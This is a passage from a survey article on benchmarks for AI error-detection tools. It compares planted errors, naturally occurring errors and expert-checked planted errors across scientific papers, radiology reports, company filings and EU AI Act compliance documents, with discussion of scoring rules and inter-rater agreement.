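The planting has five stages. First, a program finds suitable places, such as equations, proofs and paragraphs that make a claim. Gemini 3 Flash then chooses among them, writes the replacement text and explains why it is wrong. Another program drops edits that change nothing, overlap with each other or break the LaTeX. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answers four questions about each remaining edit: whether the new passage is well formed, whether the paper contains anything definite to check it against, whether the edit contradicts that evidence, and whether the edit is only a typo or cosmetic change. Finally, a program puts the surviving edits into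 the file.

Checking that a document contains evidence of the planted error is particularly important when the document is real. Someone who invents a company's files knows which other documents depend on an invoice total, but someone who changes a number in a stranger's physics paper may not know whether the paper uses it again. If it doesn't, the new number may be as plausible as the old one, leaving readers no way to tell that it is wrong.

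Some faulty edits got through. One of the researchers checked 40 edits, ten of each type, and judged 33 to be valid errors, two not to be errors and five to be ambiguous. In one faulty edit, the model had replaced only the multiplication sign in 5 × 10⁻⁶, which left the meaningless "5 × 10⁻¹² 10⁻⁶". In others, nothing definite in the paper contradicted the new claim. The valid share is 82.5%, or about 80% when the four types are weighted by how common they are in the benchmark. With only 40 edits checked, the true figure could be ten points higher or lower.

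Other projects have had similar trouble. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes errors that a language model planted in papers accepted by the AI conference AAAI. Two people inspected the same 35 errors. They agreed that 22 were errors a peer reviewer should catch and that 9 were too minor to mention, and they disagreed about the other 4. The annotators for *Not Search, But Scan* (2026), a benchmark that requires models to scan whole papers, started with 3,500 candidate errors and discarded 1,700, partly to balance the categories. They then revised 1,541 of the remaining 1,800. If an invalid edit stays in a benchmark, an auditor that rightly passes it loses marks.

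The best auditor in the study by Nguyen and colleagues was OpenAIReview, a free program that has a language model check a paper one passage at a time while keeping a running summary of definitions and claims. With GPT-5.5, it found 71.6% of the planted errors in a subset of 24 papers; the researchers did not run the expensive models on all 74. GPT-5.5 found 59.8% when given the whole paper in a single prompt. The running summary helped mainly with errors in prose and hardly at all with surface errors, which a reader can usually catch within one equation. OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 found 92% of the errors in econometrics but only 46% in computational complexity, a branch of theoretical computer science.

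The researchers ran OpenAIReview on six language models, which together found 83.3% of the errors. The models evidently miss different errors, so a journal could catch more by using several. But it would also have to read all their false alarms, which the benchmark does not count.

Two other review systems, one of them the commercial tool Reviewer3, found less than 27%. Nguyen and colleagues think this is because both list only the five to ten most important problems in a paper. Even if every comment were correct, they could cover only a fraction of 46 errors. Editors also don't normally receive papers with so many mistakes, and they might find a short list of the worst problems more useful than a long one.

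Nguyen and colleagues raise another concern, which applies to most benchmarks of this kind. Language models wrote the errors, screened them, and then searched for them. If models tend to detect the same sorts of mistakes that they plant, the benchmark will overstate their recall.

### Making the errors hard to find

Planted errors can also be so easy to find that a test can't separate good auditors from bad ones. Xi and colleagues dealt with this in FLAWS by discarding the errors that a model could find. They first had a language model list the falsifiable claims in each of 623 machine learning papers and write an error that undermined each claim. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5 for this, in separate runs.

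The model had to plant conceptual mistakes that the paper's authors might really have made, not typos, bad grammar or sentences that flatly contradict their neighbours. It could alter several passages so that the rest of the paper agreed with the error, which avoids the inconsistencies that changing a single paragraph can leave. About half the errors in the finished benchmark concern a paper's assumptions. People who checked 118 of the errors found no surface inconsistencies in the text and judged 110 of the errors valid. Most of the other eight restated an assumption or drew attention to a weakness the paper already had.

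The researchers then filtered the errors in two steps. First, a fresh copy of the model that wrote each error estimated whether a language model reviewing the paper would find it more than about 20% of the time. If so, the researchers discarded the error. For the rest, they gave the model the altered paper, told it that someone had planted an error in a claim, and asked it to find the error. They discarded every error it found. This left 632 of the 9,154 errors written by GPT 5 and 1,560 of the 4,025 written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. After removing files that would not compile and keeping one error per paper from each model, the researchers had 713 altered papers.

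In the test, five leading models from late 2025 could each return up to ten passages, ranked by seriousness. GPT 5 did best, including the planted error among its passages in 39.1% of cases and among its first three in 19.2%. Gemini 2.5 Pro came last with 19.8%, but it usually returned only four passages. In a smaller trial with 115 errors in papers on software, security and computer systems, GPT 5 reached 46.3%.

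Because of the filtering, these figures do not estimate what share of serious errors GPT 5 would find in ordinary papers. Suppose a model plants 100 errors and an auditor can find 80 of them. If a filter removes 70 of those 80 and none of the other 20, the auditor will find 10 of the remaining 30. Its recall will drop from 80% to 33%, although it is no worse at the task. Hard errors are still useful for comparing auditors, because a test that every auditor passes reveals little about how they differ.

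For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak worked with Claude to draw up 62 categories of error, in areas such as statistics, measurement, and cause and effect, and planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers. The first errors were so basic that the models found nearly all of them. Litvak then remade the errors over several rounds and found that making good ones meant deleting text as well as changing it. One deletion removed a statistical step that a meta-analysis, a study that combines earlier results, needs to be valid. Another removed the sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main outcome.

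GPT-5.5 found the most errors in the final set of 100, with 71, and Reviewer3 found the fewest, with 30. Together, the systems found 93, and the seven they missed were all omissions.

One of the seven was the removal of a paper's disclosures about pre-registration (filing a study plan in advance) and its assurance that it had reported every measure, experimental condition and exclusion. Without these, a reader can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and reported only the ones that worked. Litvak argues that a careful reviewer would ask about them. That seems right, but many published psychology papers never had such an assurance, so the altered paper looks like an ordinary one with weaker disclosure. It is debatable whether an auditor that doesn't comment on this has missed an error. Litvak's auditors had only the altered paper, whereas those tested by Fox and colleagues had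 a transcript that showed what was missing.

Litvak also ran the general-purpose models three times on each paper and found that the repeat runs caught nothing new, whereas extra reviews did help on the Contradiction Benchmark. The first run may have produced so many comments that a second had little to add. In one setting, GPT-5.5 made 704 comments on the ten papers, about 70 per paper. It is not known how many of these were correct, because Litvak did not check the original papers for existing errors.

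### Finding the place and finding the error

An auditor might quote the altered sentence but object to something else in it, or explain the error correctly while quoting a different sentence. Whether it gets credit depends on how the tester matches findings to the answer key.

Xi and colleagues require only the right place. They compare each passage that the auditor returns with the passages in the key, and count how many words they would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. If this number is d and the longer passage has L words, the similarity is

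S = 1 − d/L.

For example, if the key has a 20-word sentence and the auditor returns it with four words missing, S is 1 − 4/20, or 0.8. Anything above 0.5 counts as a match. The full method also compares groups of sentences within longer passages, and an LLM judge can accept a match that scores 0.5 or below. An auditor therefore gets credit for finding the right sentence even if it describes the error wrongly. The key also includes every passage that a language model identified as affected by the error, as well as the altered ones, so an auditor has more passages it can match.

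Nguyen and colleagues count a planted error as found only if the auditor's comment quotes roughly the altered text and explains the error well enough. An LLM judge rates how well the explanation fits the planted error from 1 to 5, and a rating of 3 or more passes. This rule can be unfair to an auditor that notices a contradiction between two passages and explains it properly but quotes the unaltered one.

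Human checks of the judges vary widely in size. For FLAWS, two annotators each decided whether the auditors had found the errors in a sample of papers, and they agreed in 253 of 285 cases. In those 253 cases, the automatic method accepted 98% of the finds that the annotators accepted, and the annotators had accepted 91% of the finds that it accepted. Litvak checked only a few of the judge's decisions. Zubeldia and colleagues took the majority verdict of three judges from different companies. The judges were unanimous in 93.5% of 4,084 decisions, but models can share a mistake, and a person checked the verdicts on only one paper.

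### Comparing the scores

| Benchmark | Planted errors | Errors in each altered paper | What counts as a match | Best score by one auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teo and colleagues | 1,164 | 1 | The review identifies the contradiction | 41%, with four reviews |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 3,365 | 29 to 60 | The comment quotes the altered text and explains the error | 71.6%, on 24 of the 74 papers |
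| Xi and colleagues | 713 | 1 | One of up to ten passages is in the right place | 39.1% |
| Litvak | 100 | 10 | The comment corresponds to the planted error | 71% |

All four benchmarks use real papers, errors created with the help of language models, and an LLM judge. They measure recall but not the false-alarm rate, and none has a list of the natural errors in its papers. Only Teo and colleagues also ran their auditors on papers that had known natural errors and had been withdrawn by their authors.

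The scores are still not comparable. The top scores from Litvak and from Nguyen and colleagues, both about 71% with GPT-5.5, probably match by coincidence, though Litvak describes the two sets of results as very similar. Litvak kept remaking the errors while the models found nearly all of them, so another round could have lowered the score. The score from Nguyen and colleagues depends on the mix of errors, and would have been 47% with only surface errors and 85% with only experimental errors. Similarly, the 41% on the Contradiction Benchmark would have been 73% if the researchers had contradicted only main claims.

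The prompt can affect a system's score as much as the planted errors do. Zubeldia and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the same altered machine learning papers with two different prompts. It found 11% of the errors when a one-sentence prompt asked for a referee report, and 51% when a long prompt told it what to check. Teo and colleagues tested systems that write general reviews, while Xi and colleagues asked directly for the most serious errors, so their similar scores of 41% and 39% are weak evidence about which set of errors is harder. Comparisons within one benchmark are safer. For example, GPT-5.5 scored 59.8% when it answered a single prompt and 71.6% when it worked through OpenAIReview, with the same planted errors and matching rule.

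## The case for testing on errors that occurred naturally

A hospital buys an AI auditor to find the mistakes that its own staff and software make, so the most direct test is to run the auditor on mistakes of that kind. People who favour this test accept that planting errors gives a cleaner answer key, but they think the planted errors may not be the ones that matter in practice. Kamoi, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses*, make the strongest claim, that "artificial mistakes cannot evaluate error detection in realistic settings". *RTLReviewBench* (2026), a study of language models that review chip designs, concludes that benchmarks in its field "should use real bugs", because the models missed real bugs more often than planted ones. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language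 Models*, worry that a model can do well on artificial errors but poorly in a hospital where other errors occur.

A tester can plant only the errors that a person or a language model thinks of. In a companion study to their benchmark, Fox and colleagues checked notes by three commercial AI scribes, which draft clinical notes from consultations. Two of the three documented physical examinations in telephone consultations, where no examination can take place. Someone listing likely mistakes could easily leave that one out.

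Planted errors can also have the wrong mix of error types, which changes an auditor's overall recall. Zhou and colleagues tested models on 1,431 errors that radiologists had made in ordinary work, of which 39% were omissions. They also tested them on English reports with 148 planted errors, of which only 10% were omissions. GPT-4 found 65% of the natural errors. If those errors had had the same mix of types as the planted ones, and GPT-4's recall on each type had stayed the same, it would have found about 71%.

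A tester could plant each type of error in its natural proportion if anyone knew those proportions. Some figures exist for Wikipedia. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that 55% of the inconsistencies in its sample concerned numbers, and that 42% of those were off by one, often in a date. Most records have no similar figures. Zubeldia and colleagues acknowledge that their categories of planted error may not match the errors that occur naturally in papers. Litvak would like to weight the results by how often each error turns up in a random sample of empirical papers, but nobody has that distribution.

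Kamoi and colleagues built an early alternative, ReaLMistake. They gave GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B three tasks, such as checking a claim against evidence, and 14 academics and graduate students spent about 90 hours labelling 900 of the responses. GPT-4 found only 7% of the errors in its own fact-checking answers, while people found 95% in a sample. Both models are now out of date, but the method still works with newer ones. The errors were not entirely natural, because the researchers designed the tasks so that GPT-4 would fail more than half the time.

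### Papers that authors corrected or withdrew

Other benchmark builders look for errors that somebody has already reported. Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) did this in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* to build SPOT, a benchmark of errors in published papers. They started with papers that authors had withdrawn from the preprint server arXiv and with comments on PubPeer. They used GPT-4o to keep only the comments that pointed to a particular section, equation, figure or table, which left 27,233 cases. They then removed errors that a reader could confirm only with outside material, and papers from before 2024, which GPT-4o might have seen in training. This left 273 cases.

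Son and colleagues then kept only errors that the paper's own authors had admitted, either by withdrawing the paper or by replying to the comment. One group checked that the error was visible in an archived copy of the paper, and a second group checked the first group's work. The finished benchmark has 83 papers with 91 errors, of which 59 led to a published correction and 32 to a retraction.

OpenAI's o3 did best of the ten models in the original test, with a recall of 21.1% and a precision of 6.1%. No other model found more than about 10% of the errors. But o3's results varied widely by kind of error. Over four attempts, it found 63% of the errors in equations and proofs at least once, but none of the duplicated images. GPT-4.1, a weaker model overall, found 44% of the duplicated images. A journal worried about image manipulation could not have learned this from a test with errors planted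 only in text.

Newer models do much better on at least part of SPOT. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) tested AI systems on the 29 equation and proof errors in SPOT's mathematics and computer science papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of them in a single reading, and the Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) found 89.7%. PAT divides a paper into segments, has agents check each one, and combines their reports.

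Jayaram and colleagues compare these figures with the original 21.1% but warn that the scores are not directly comparable. Their LLM judge accepted any description logically equivalent to the listed error, whereas the original scoring was stricter, and a person checked every decision. The 21.1% also covers the whole benchmark, including the duplicated images, so some of the apparent progress comes from leaving out the kinds of error that o3 could not find. With only 29 errors, the difference between 55.2% and 89.7% is ten errors, and the 95% confidence interval around the lower figure runs from about 38% to 72%.

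In *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, Zhang and Abernethy (2025) built a larger set, WithdrarXiv-Check, by relying on the withdrawal comments alone. They began with 6,018 papers that authors had withdrawn because of a critical error. A language model picked out 2,190 comments that seemed to specify the error. The researchers read these and removed, among others, errors undetectable from the manuscript and a suspicious group of comments that all cited "a crucial sign error in equation 1", apparently a template. They kept 1,225 cases and used 245 of them as a test.

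Each model could report up to five problems per paper, and an error counted as found if two LLM judges agreed that one of those problems was the one in the author's comment. o3 found 48% of the errors when it read the PDF and 51% when it read the LaTeX source. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found 11% from the PDF, largely because it reported no problems in 65% of the papers.

### Company filings and radiology reports

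In accounting, a computer program can find natural errors. Large American companies file their accounts in XBRL, a format that gives each figure a machine-readable tag and records which figures should add up to which. The Data Quality Committee publishes automated rules for checking these filings, and each violation produces an error message. For *FinAuditing*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 4,545 messages about 372 companies and kept the nine most common types of error. GPT-4o-mini extracted the details from each message, and people checked half of its output. This produced 1,102 test cases from 218 filings.

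Scores depend heavily on the task. When models had to find wrongly tagged items, the best of 13 named at least one correctly in only 12% of cases. When they had to report a figure and recalculate what it should have been, the best was right 14% of the time. But GPT-4o scored 92% when the prompt named two related items and asked which of three errors connected them. That task is closer to classifying errors than to finding them, since the model is told that something is wrong. A limit of 512 tokens (roughly 400 words) per answer, including any reasoning, may explain some of the very low scores. Two models scored zero at both finding wrongly tagged items and classifying errors, but one of them was the best at recalculating figures.

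A company could also run the committee's rules itself, for free and without misapplying them. The errors in FinAuditing are natural, but a simple program can detect all of them. An AI auditor would be more useful for errors that no rule covers, and the benchmark has none of those. It also has no error-free cases from which to calculate a false-alarm rate.

Hospitals keep records of corrections that radiologists make to each other's reports. Zhou and colleagues collected 4,480 corrected reports from one Chinese hospital. They excluded disputed reports, reports that needed another look at the images, and reports changed because of a misdiagnosis. This left 1,363 reports with 1,551 errors. A junior radiologist marked the errors, language models suggested others, and a senior radiologist made the final decision.

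DeepSeek-R1 found 89% of the errors in the main test. On a smaller set, it found 83% and wrongly flagged 3% of the error-free reports, while senior radiologists found 78% on average. DeepSeek-R1 was also one of the models that suggested errors for the answer key. The senior radiologist could reject its suggestions, but the key could include errors that only DeepSeek-R1 noticed and not those that only GPT-4 would have noticed. This may have helped DeepSeek-R1 when it was compared with the other models and with people.

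The most thorough radiology study, *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), avoids this problem. Two senior radiologists independently read each of 95,582 reports from a hospital in Kunming, without seeing any model's output, and then settled their disagreements. They found errors in 4,431 reports, or 4.6%. The language model Qwen3 flagged 99% of these, and 90% of the reports it flagged did contain an error. At a second hospital, the average of its accuracy on reports with errors and on reports without them was 94%.

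The study counts only errors that a reader can detect from the report's own text. An omission, for example, is a finding that appears in one section but not in another, so the auditor still has text to check against. If a radiologist overlooked a tumour entirely, the report would count as correct. Zhou and colleagues likewise excluded misdiagnoses, which are among the errors a hospital would most like to catch.

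| Benchmark | Natural errors | Who or what identified them | Best original result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues | 91 in 83 papers | Readers and authors, with the authors' confirmation | 21% of errors found |
| Zhang and Abernethy | 1,225 withdrawn papers, 245 of them in the test | The papers' authors | 51% of errors found |
| Wang, Wang and colleagues | 1,102 cases from company filings | An automatic rule-checker | 12%, 92% and 14% on three tasks |
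| Zhou and colleagues | 1,551 in 1,363 radiology reports | Radiologists, with suggestions from language models | 89% of errors found |
| Wang, Zhang and colleagues | 4,431 faulty reports among 95,582 | Two senior radiologists | 99% of faulty reports flagged |

Natural errors vary in difficulty. A swapped "left" and "right" in a short report and a gap in a long proof are both natural, but an auditor's score on one kind of error is a poor guide to its score on the other. A buyer who wants to test on natural errors therefore needs errors from records like their own, and often no public collection of those exists.

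### Errors that never reach the answer key

Many withdrawal comments are too vague for a tester to use. Zhang and Abernethy quote one that mentions only "some mistakes", and their first filter removed almost two thirds of the papers because the comment did not clearly specify the error. Comments about other problems can also be vague. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes 26 mathematics papers that authors withdrew because the result was already known, and in 14 cases the author did not identify the earlier work. Filtering leaves usable cases, but the errors that authors describe clearly may differ from those they describe vaguely.

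Even the surviving comments are often so brief that judges can disagree about whether a review matches them. When o3 reviewed the PDFs, it found 80% of the errors in WithdrarXiv-Check according to Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge, but 50% according to o3 as judge. In one case, an auditor had reported a missing factor in an unnumbered equation, while the author had blamed equation 13. Gemini judged it "extremely likely" that these were the same equation. A strict judge can instead be unfair to the auditor. *Beyond Imitation* reports that some reviews of these papers got no credit because they identified a different problem from the one in the author's comment.

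A more basic difficulty is that a natural error can enter the key only after somebody has found it. Suppose one kind of error makes up a share t of all the errors in a set of records, and people notice and report a fraction d of that kind. Its share of the answer key is then

k = td / (the sum of td over all kinds).

For example, suppose half the errors in some reports are typing errors and half are errors of reasoning. If people notice 60% of the typing errors but only 10% of the reasoning errors, typing errors will make up 86% of the key. An auditor that finds 90% of typing errors and 30% of reasoning errors has a true recall of 60%, but it will score 81% on this key. The gap will be wider if, within each kind, people notice the errors that the auditor finds most easily.

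Benchmark builders change the mix of errors further when they select cases. SPOT at first contained so many duplicated images that Son and colleagues removed some to keep one kind of error from dominating. *PRISMM-Bench* (2025), a collection of inconsistencies that peer reviewers noticed, uses only rejected or withdrawn submissions without a rebuttal, because authors usually fix such problems when they respond to reviewers. Both decisions are sensible, but the resulting mix differs from what an auditor would see at a journal. This weakens one of the main arguments for natural errors but not the other, which is that real mistakes include some that no tester would have invented.

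Unlisted errors also make precision hard to measure. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes an AI checker that reported 316 possible mistakes in 60 randomly chosen AI papers. Human researchers confirmed 263 of them, or more than four per paper, and considered 86 of those more substantive. If a paper has one listed error and four unlisted ones, an auditor that correctly reports all five scores 20% precision when the tester treats the list as complete.

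Son and colleagues treated their list of errors as complete. They defended this with case studies in which experts examined two models' reports on withdrawn papers in mathematics and materials science. The experts found only one real error missing from the list, a wrong unit for a surface area. This does not necessarily conflict with the finding of 263 confirmed mistakes, since the models and papers differed and many of those mistakes were minor. But a few case studies are weak support for treating every unlisted error that a model reports in 83 papers as false, and a stronger auditor would presumably find more unlisted errors than the models of early 2025 did.

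Son and colleagues advise readers who doubt that the list is complete to look at recall instead of precision. That is a fair reply to doubts about precision, but recall on a list of reported errors still leaves out the errors that nobody noticed. The researchers behind the AI checker estimated its recall by planting 90 mistakes, and it found 60% of them.

Another reply is to have several people read every record, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues did. The overlap between two readers gives a rough estimate of how many errors both missed, by the same reasoning as the fish count. If one reader finds 40 errors, the other finds 35, and 28 are the same, then the second reader has found 70% of the first reader's errors. The second reader's 35 errors should therefore be about 70% of all the errors, which makes the total about 50. Together the readers have found 47, so about three are missing. But the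 estimate assumes that all errors are equally easy to find, and it leaves out any that are too subtle for either reader.

Reading everything also takes a long time. The radiologists in a timed part of the Kunming study took about a minute per report. At that speed, each of the two senior radiologists would have needed some 2,300 hours to read the 140,421 reports from both hospitals. Few testers have that much time for short reports, let alone for research papers with long proofs.

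### When the reference notes are wrong

Some medical benchmarks instead use real records as the standard of correctness. Public datasets pair the transcript of a consultation with a clinician's reference note, and testers score an AI-written note by how well it agrees with the reference, which works only if the reference is right.

Fox and colleagues audited 98 of these reference notes against their own transcripts, 53 from the PriMock57 collection and 45 from ACI-Bench. They did not count valid paraphrases as discrepancies. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and the average was 10.7 per note in PriMock57 and 7.1 in ACI-Bench. The PriMock57 notes had 1,030 discrepancies including minor ones, and 56% of these were missing facts. Others were plain errors or stated something uncertain as certain. In one example, a remark that begins "i think you've got a little contusion" became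 a definite diagnosis.

These figures may overstate how bad the notes are. Fox and colleagues compared each note with everything the transcript established, but they acknowledge that a concise note can properly leave some of that out, so a clinician may have chosen to omit some of the missing facts. The importance grades are also uncertain. The audit graded 345 of the 1,030 discrepancies as critical, but when two language models graded the importance of clinical details without a written guide, they agreed barely more often than chance.

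Still, even if nine in ten of the material discrepancies were harmless, the notes would be a poor answer key, because that would leave about one real error per note in PriMock57 and two for every three notes in ACI-Bench. Treating the notes as error-free would distort the false-alarm rate, as accidental contradictions do in invented records. An auditor that flagged all 98 notes would be right every time by the audit's standard, but its measured false-alarm rate would be 100%. Errors in the reference notes also distort the scoring of AI-written notes. If a reference note leaves out an allergy, a new note that also omits it will match, while one that records it may lose marks for adding something.

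Someone who prefers natural errors can reply that the audit is evidence against using unchecked records, not against using natural errors. The audit found hundreds of natural errors, and a tester who has the transcript can check each discrepancy and use the confirmed ones as a test. Fox and colleagues did something similar with the commercial scribes. They examined 565 notes and verified at least one failure in 31.3% of them. They still planted omissions for their main benchmark because they needed notes that were certainly missing a particular fact, and they found no public collection of such notes.

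### Answers that an auditor can look up

Withdrawal comments and corrections are usually public, so an auditor with web access may look up the error instead of detecting it. Zhang and Abernethy turned off web search for this reason. The document itself can also contain the answer. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026), three retracted articles were mistakenly included in a set of supposedly sound articles, and each had "RETRACTED:" at the start of its title. The language models reported the retraction in eight of nine cases. Son and colleagues avoided such labels by using archived copies.

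A model's training data may also have included the correction. Zhang and Abernethy think a model is unlikely to memorize a single paper from so much text, but they recommend testing on papers published after the model's training ended. This protection is temporary, as it is with planted errors in public papers. Models released in 2026 may have been trained on both the papers in SPOT and the notices about them.

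PAT's high score on SPOT raises both possibilities, especially since PAT uses Google search in its last stage, mainly to catch invented papers and theorems. In at least one case, PAT seems unlikely to have looked up the answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro, in a single reading, had accepted a false claim in a paper on Banach spaces, a topic in mathematical analysis, while PAT constructed a counterexample to it. This shows real ability on one of the 29 errors, but not how PAT found the others.

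New papers have no published corrections for an AI auditor to look up. Jayaram and colleagues offered PAT to authors before the submission deadlines of two computer science conferences, STOC and ICML, and it reviewed more than 4,700 papers. In a later survey, 35% of 733 ICML respondents and 12% of 124 STOC respondents said that PAT had found a significant gap in their theory, one that took over an hour to fix. These errors occurred naturally in unpublished papers, and the authors who confirmed them knew the work well. But the survey drew fewer than one response for every five papers, and satisfied authors may have been more likely to answer. The survey also cannot measure recall, because the authors did not know about the errors that PAT missed.

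## The case for planted errors that experts have checked

Some testers accept planted errors only if experts in the field confirm that each one is a genuine mistake and that the documents could be real. The test still has an answer key and clean copies of the documents, and the experts remove botched edits and mistakes that no professional would make.

Planting errors and having experts check them is a compromise that appeals most to testers who cannot get real records. *AIReg-Bench* tests how well language models judge whether an AI system complies with the European Union's AI Act. AI companies publish little or none of the technical documentation needed to judge this, and having experts write it would have cost too much. The researchers therefore had a language model write the documents and asked legal experts to check them.

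Expert checks can cover very different things, though. Suppose a tester takes a hospital's letter about a patient with rheumatoid arthritis and changes the methotrexate dose from once a week to once a day. The tester could ask a pharmacist four questions.

1. Is this really an error? Yes. Patients with arthritis take methotrexate weekly, and a daily dose can kill them.
2. Is the document plausible? That depends on whether the rest of the letter reads like one a hospital would send.
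3. Would this error occur in practice? Yes, doctors and pharmacists have made it.
4. How often does it occur? The pharmacist probably doesn't know.

A planted error may be one that nobody makes, such as prescribing a drug every ten minutes. Anyone who knows the drug can recognise a wrong dose, but judging whether the error is realistic takes experience of hospital letters. Finding out how often an error occurs requires a count, because pharmacists remember only the mistakes that somebody noticed.

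### Compliance documents for invented AI systems

The AI Act sets its strictest requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score people's credit. *AIReg-Bench* contains 120 excerpts of documentation that cover eight high-risk uses and five articles of the Act, on subjects such as data quality and human oversight. Each excerpt describes how one invented system deals with one article.

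Experts influenced the excerpts from the start. The researchers interviewed six compliance specialists about what they read during an assessment. The specialists knew of no universal standard, but they most often mentioned summaries of a system and its development. Some said a single technical document could serve as the main evidence, so the benchmark has one document per system. Many thought the Act's provisions on technical documentation gave the clearest guidance, so the researchers based the excerpts mainly on those. Some of the legal experts who would later rate the excerpts, including a lawyer qualified in the EU, also helped improve the prompts, and the violations became subtler than the crude ones the first short prompts had produced.

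GPT-4.1 mini worked in three steps. It first invented the system, with a name, a maker and a purpose. It then planned ways to violate a given article of the Act. For each violation, it had to quote the rule, state the standard an expert would apply, and describe a realistic breach that was "subtle and not blatant". The prompt ruled out violations that were only lies or gaps in the paperwork. Finally, the model wrote the excerpt from the plan, giving the facts without saying whether they were legal. The researchers steered a third of the excerpts towards compliance and the rest towards a violation.

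One of the invented systems, SafeRoute Traffic Monitor, predicts road hazards. According to the plan, its makers trained it mostly on data from wealthy districts, so it underestimated the danger elsewhere. In the finished excerpt, the makers report that outlying areas supplied less than 12% of the incident reports despite having about 35% of the road network.

Two qualified lawyers, three law graduates and a law student rated the excerpts after a training session. Three of them read each excerpt, which the researchers expected to take about 20 minutes. Each rater scored the probability that the system complied with the article and the plausibility of the excerpt, both from 1 to 5, and explained both scores in writing.

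Of the 360 plausibility scores, 276 (77%) were 4 or 5, and 34 were 1 or 2. The SafeRoute excerpt got 3, 2 and 5. The expert who gave it 2 noticed that it had exact figures for the bias but none for the attempts to correct it, and wrote that this "felt intentional". If a person can sense a planted flaw, a language model may be able to as well. The expert who gave it 5 would have expected much the same from a real compliance document.

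The answer key is the median of the three experts' compliance scores, whatever the model had planned. This is reasonable because a plan to break a rule does not guarantee that the finished document shows a breach, and courts have yet to interpret the Act. But it gives up the main advantage of planting errors, which is that the tester knows the answer before anyone reads the document. One excerpt about credit scoring got compliance scores of 1, 5 and 5, so the key rates that system as very likely to comply. A model that gave it a 1, as the first expert did, would lose marks.

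The experts judged whether each excerpt showed a violation and whether it read like real documentation. The researchers did not separately ask them whether companies commit such violations, or how often. The experts had hardly any real documentation for comparison, so even to judge plausibility they had to imagine what a large company would submit. The researchers acknowledge that a benchmark built from real documents would be valuable and encourage anyone who has such documents to publish them.

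### Agreement beyond chance

When several experts rate the same items, a tester can use their agreement to judge how far to trust the ratings. The simplest measure is the percentage of items on which they agree, but it can mislead when most items get the same verdict. Suppose two experts read the same 100 documents and call each one plausible or implausible.

| | Second expert: plausible | Second expert: implausible |
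|---|---|---|
| First expert: plausible | 85 | 5 |
| First expert: implausible | 5 | 5 |

The two experts agree on 90 of the 100 documents. But each expert calls 90% of the documents plausible, so they would often agree even if they gave their verdicts at random in that proportion. Both would say "plausible" 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and "implausible" 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, for 82% agreement by chance.

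Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (p − c)/(1 − c) = (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. The 0.44 reflects a real weakness in the ratings. The second expert agreed about only five of the ten documents that the first called implausible, and a tester who wants to remove bad documents needs the experts to agree on which ones are bad. If the experts had each rejected ten documents with no overlap, they would still have agreed on 80 of the 100, but kappa would have been −0.11.

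Kappa also depends on the share of documents that experts call plausible. If each expert had called half of them plausible, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80. Comparing the kappas of two benchmarks is therefore risky unless their experts rejected similar shares of the documents.

*AIReg-Bench* uses a related measure, Krippendorff's alpha, which works with more than two raters and can count a disagreement between 1 and 5 as worse than one between 4 and 5. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. For the compliance scores it was 0.651, which the researchers call moderate and too low for strong conclusions. Much of the disagreement came from two raters, one who scored low and one who scored high. Without them, alpha would have been 0.786, but the researchers kept their scores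 to avoid dropping data after seeing the results.

That alpha covers only compliance. For plausibility, two raters scoring at random in the observed proportions would agree about 64% of the time on whether an excerpt deserved at least a 4. The high scores therefore show that the experts found most excerpts believable, but not that they agreed on which ones were weak.

### Experts who choose and screen the errors

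In *ReXErr*, Rao, Zhang and colleagues had experts help choose the errors and then check the results. They wanted realistic mistakes in chest X-ray reports for developing and testing systems that correct such reports. Three radiologists helped them choose 12 types of error, drawing on their knowledge of human mistakes and on AI-written reports that radiologists had already marked up. GPT-4o then planted three errors in each of a large set of real reports. A program first searched each report for keywords so that GPT-4o would change the position of a medical device, for example, only if the report mentioned one.

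A clinician compared 100 altered reports with the originals and judged whether a person or an AI system could have written them. The clinician accepted 83 and rejected the other 17 because they contained implausible errors. In one, GPT-4o had replaced a pacemaker with a breathing tube in a sentence about leads in the heart. With a sample of 100, the true share of plausible reports could be from about 74% to 89%. Each report had three errors, so the share of individual errors that were plausible was probably higher. If implausible errors occurred independently, that share would be about 94%, because 0.94³ is about 0.83.

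The radiologists' list covers errors that happen in practice, but a sampling program set how often each one appears in the benchmark. For each report, it took one error from each of three groups. It chose evenly among the four types in the language group, so a quarter of the reports contain a word replaced by one that sounds the same, such as "know" for "no", and another quarter contain a typo. For errors that depend on what a report mentions, the program was designed to give more weight to rarer subjects. The benchmark's error frequencies therefore don't reflect how often radiologists make these mistakes. None of the 12 types simply deletes a finding. The closest type rewrites a finding as absent, which still gives an auditor a statement to check.

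Rao and colleagues also point out that many of their errors are typical of AI-written reports, but that they planted all of them in reports written by people. An auditor could encounter a believable error in a document where it would not normally occur.

Experts can also review planted errors after a language model has screened them. In *Better Call CLAUSE* (2025), language models plant contradictions in existing contracts and check them before the contracts go to experts. This saves the experts time, but the checking model may reject a contradiction that is too subtle for it to detect. Experts can correct false rejections less easily than false approvals, because they may never see the rejected contradictions.

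### Experts who write the errors

A tester can avoid some of these problems by having experts write the errors. *MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2025) used two methods to do this for 3,848 clinical texts.

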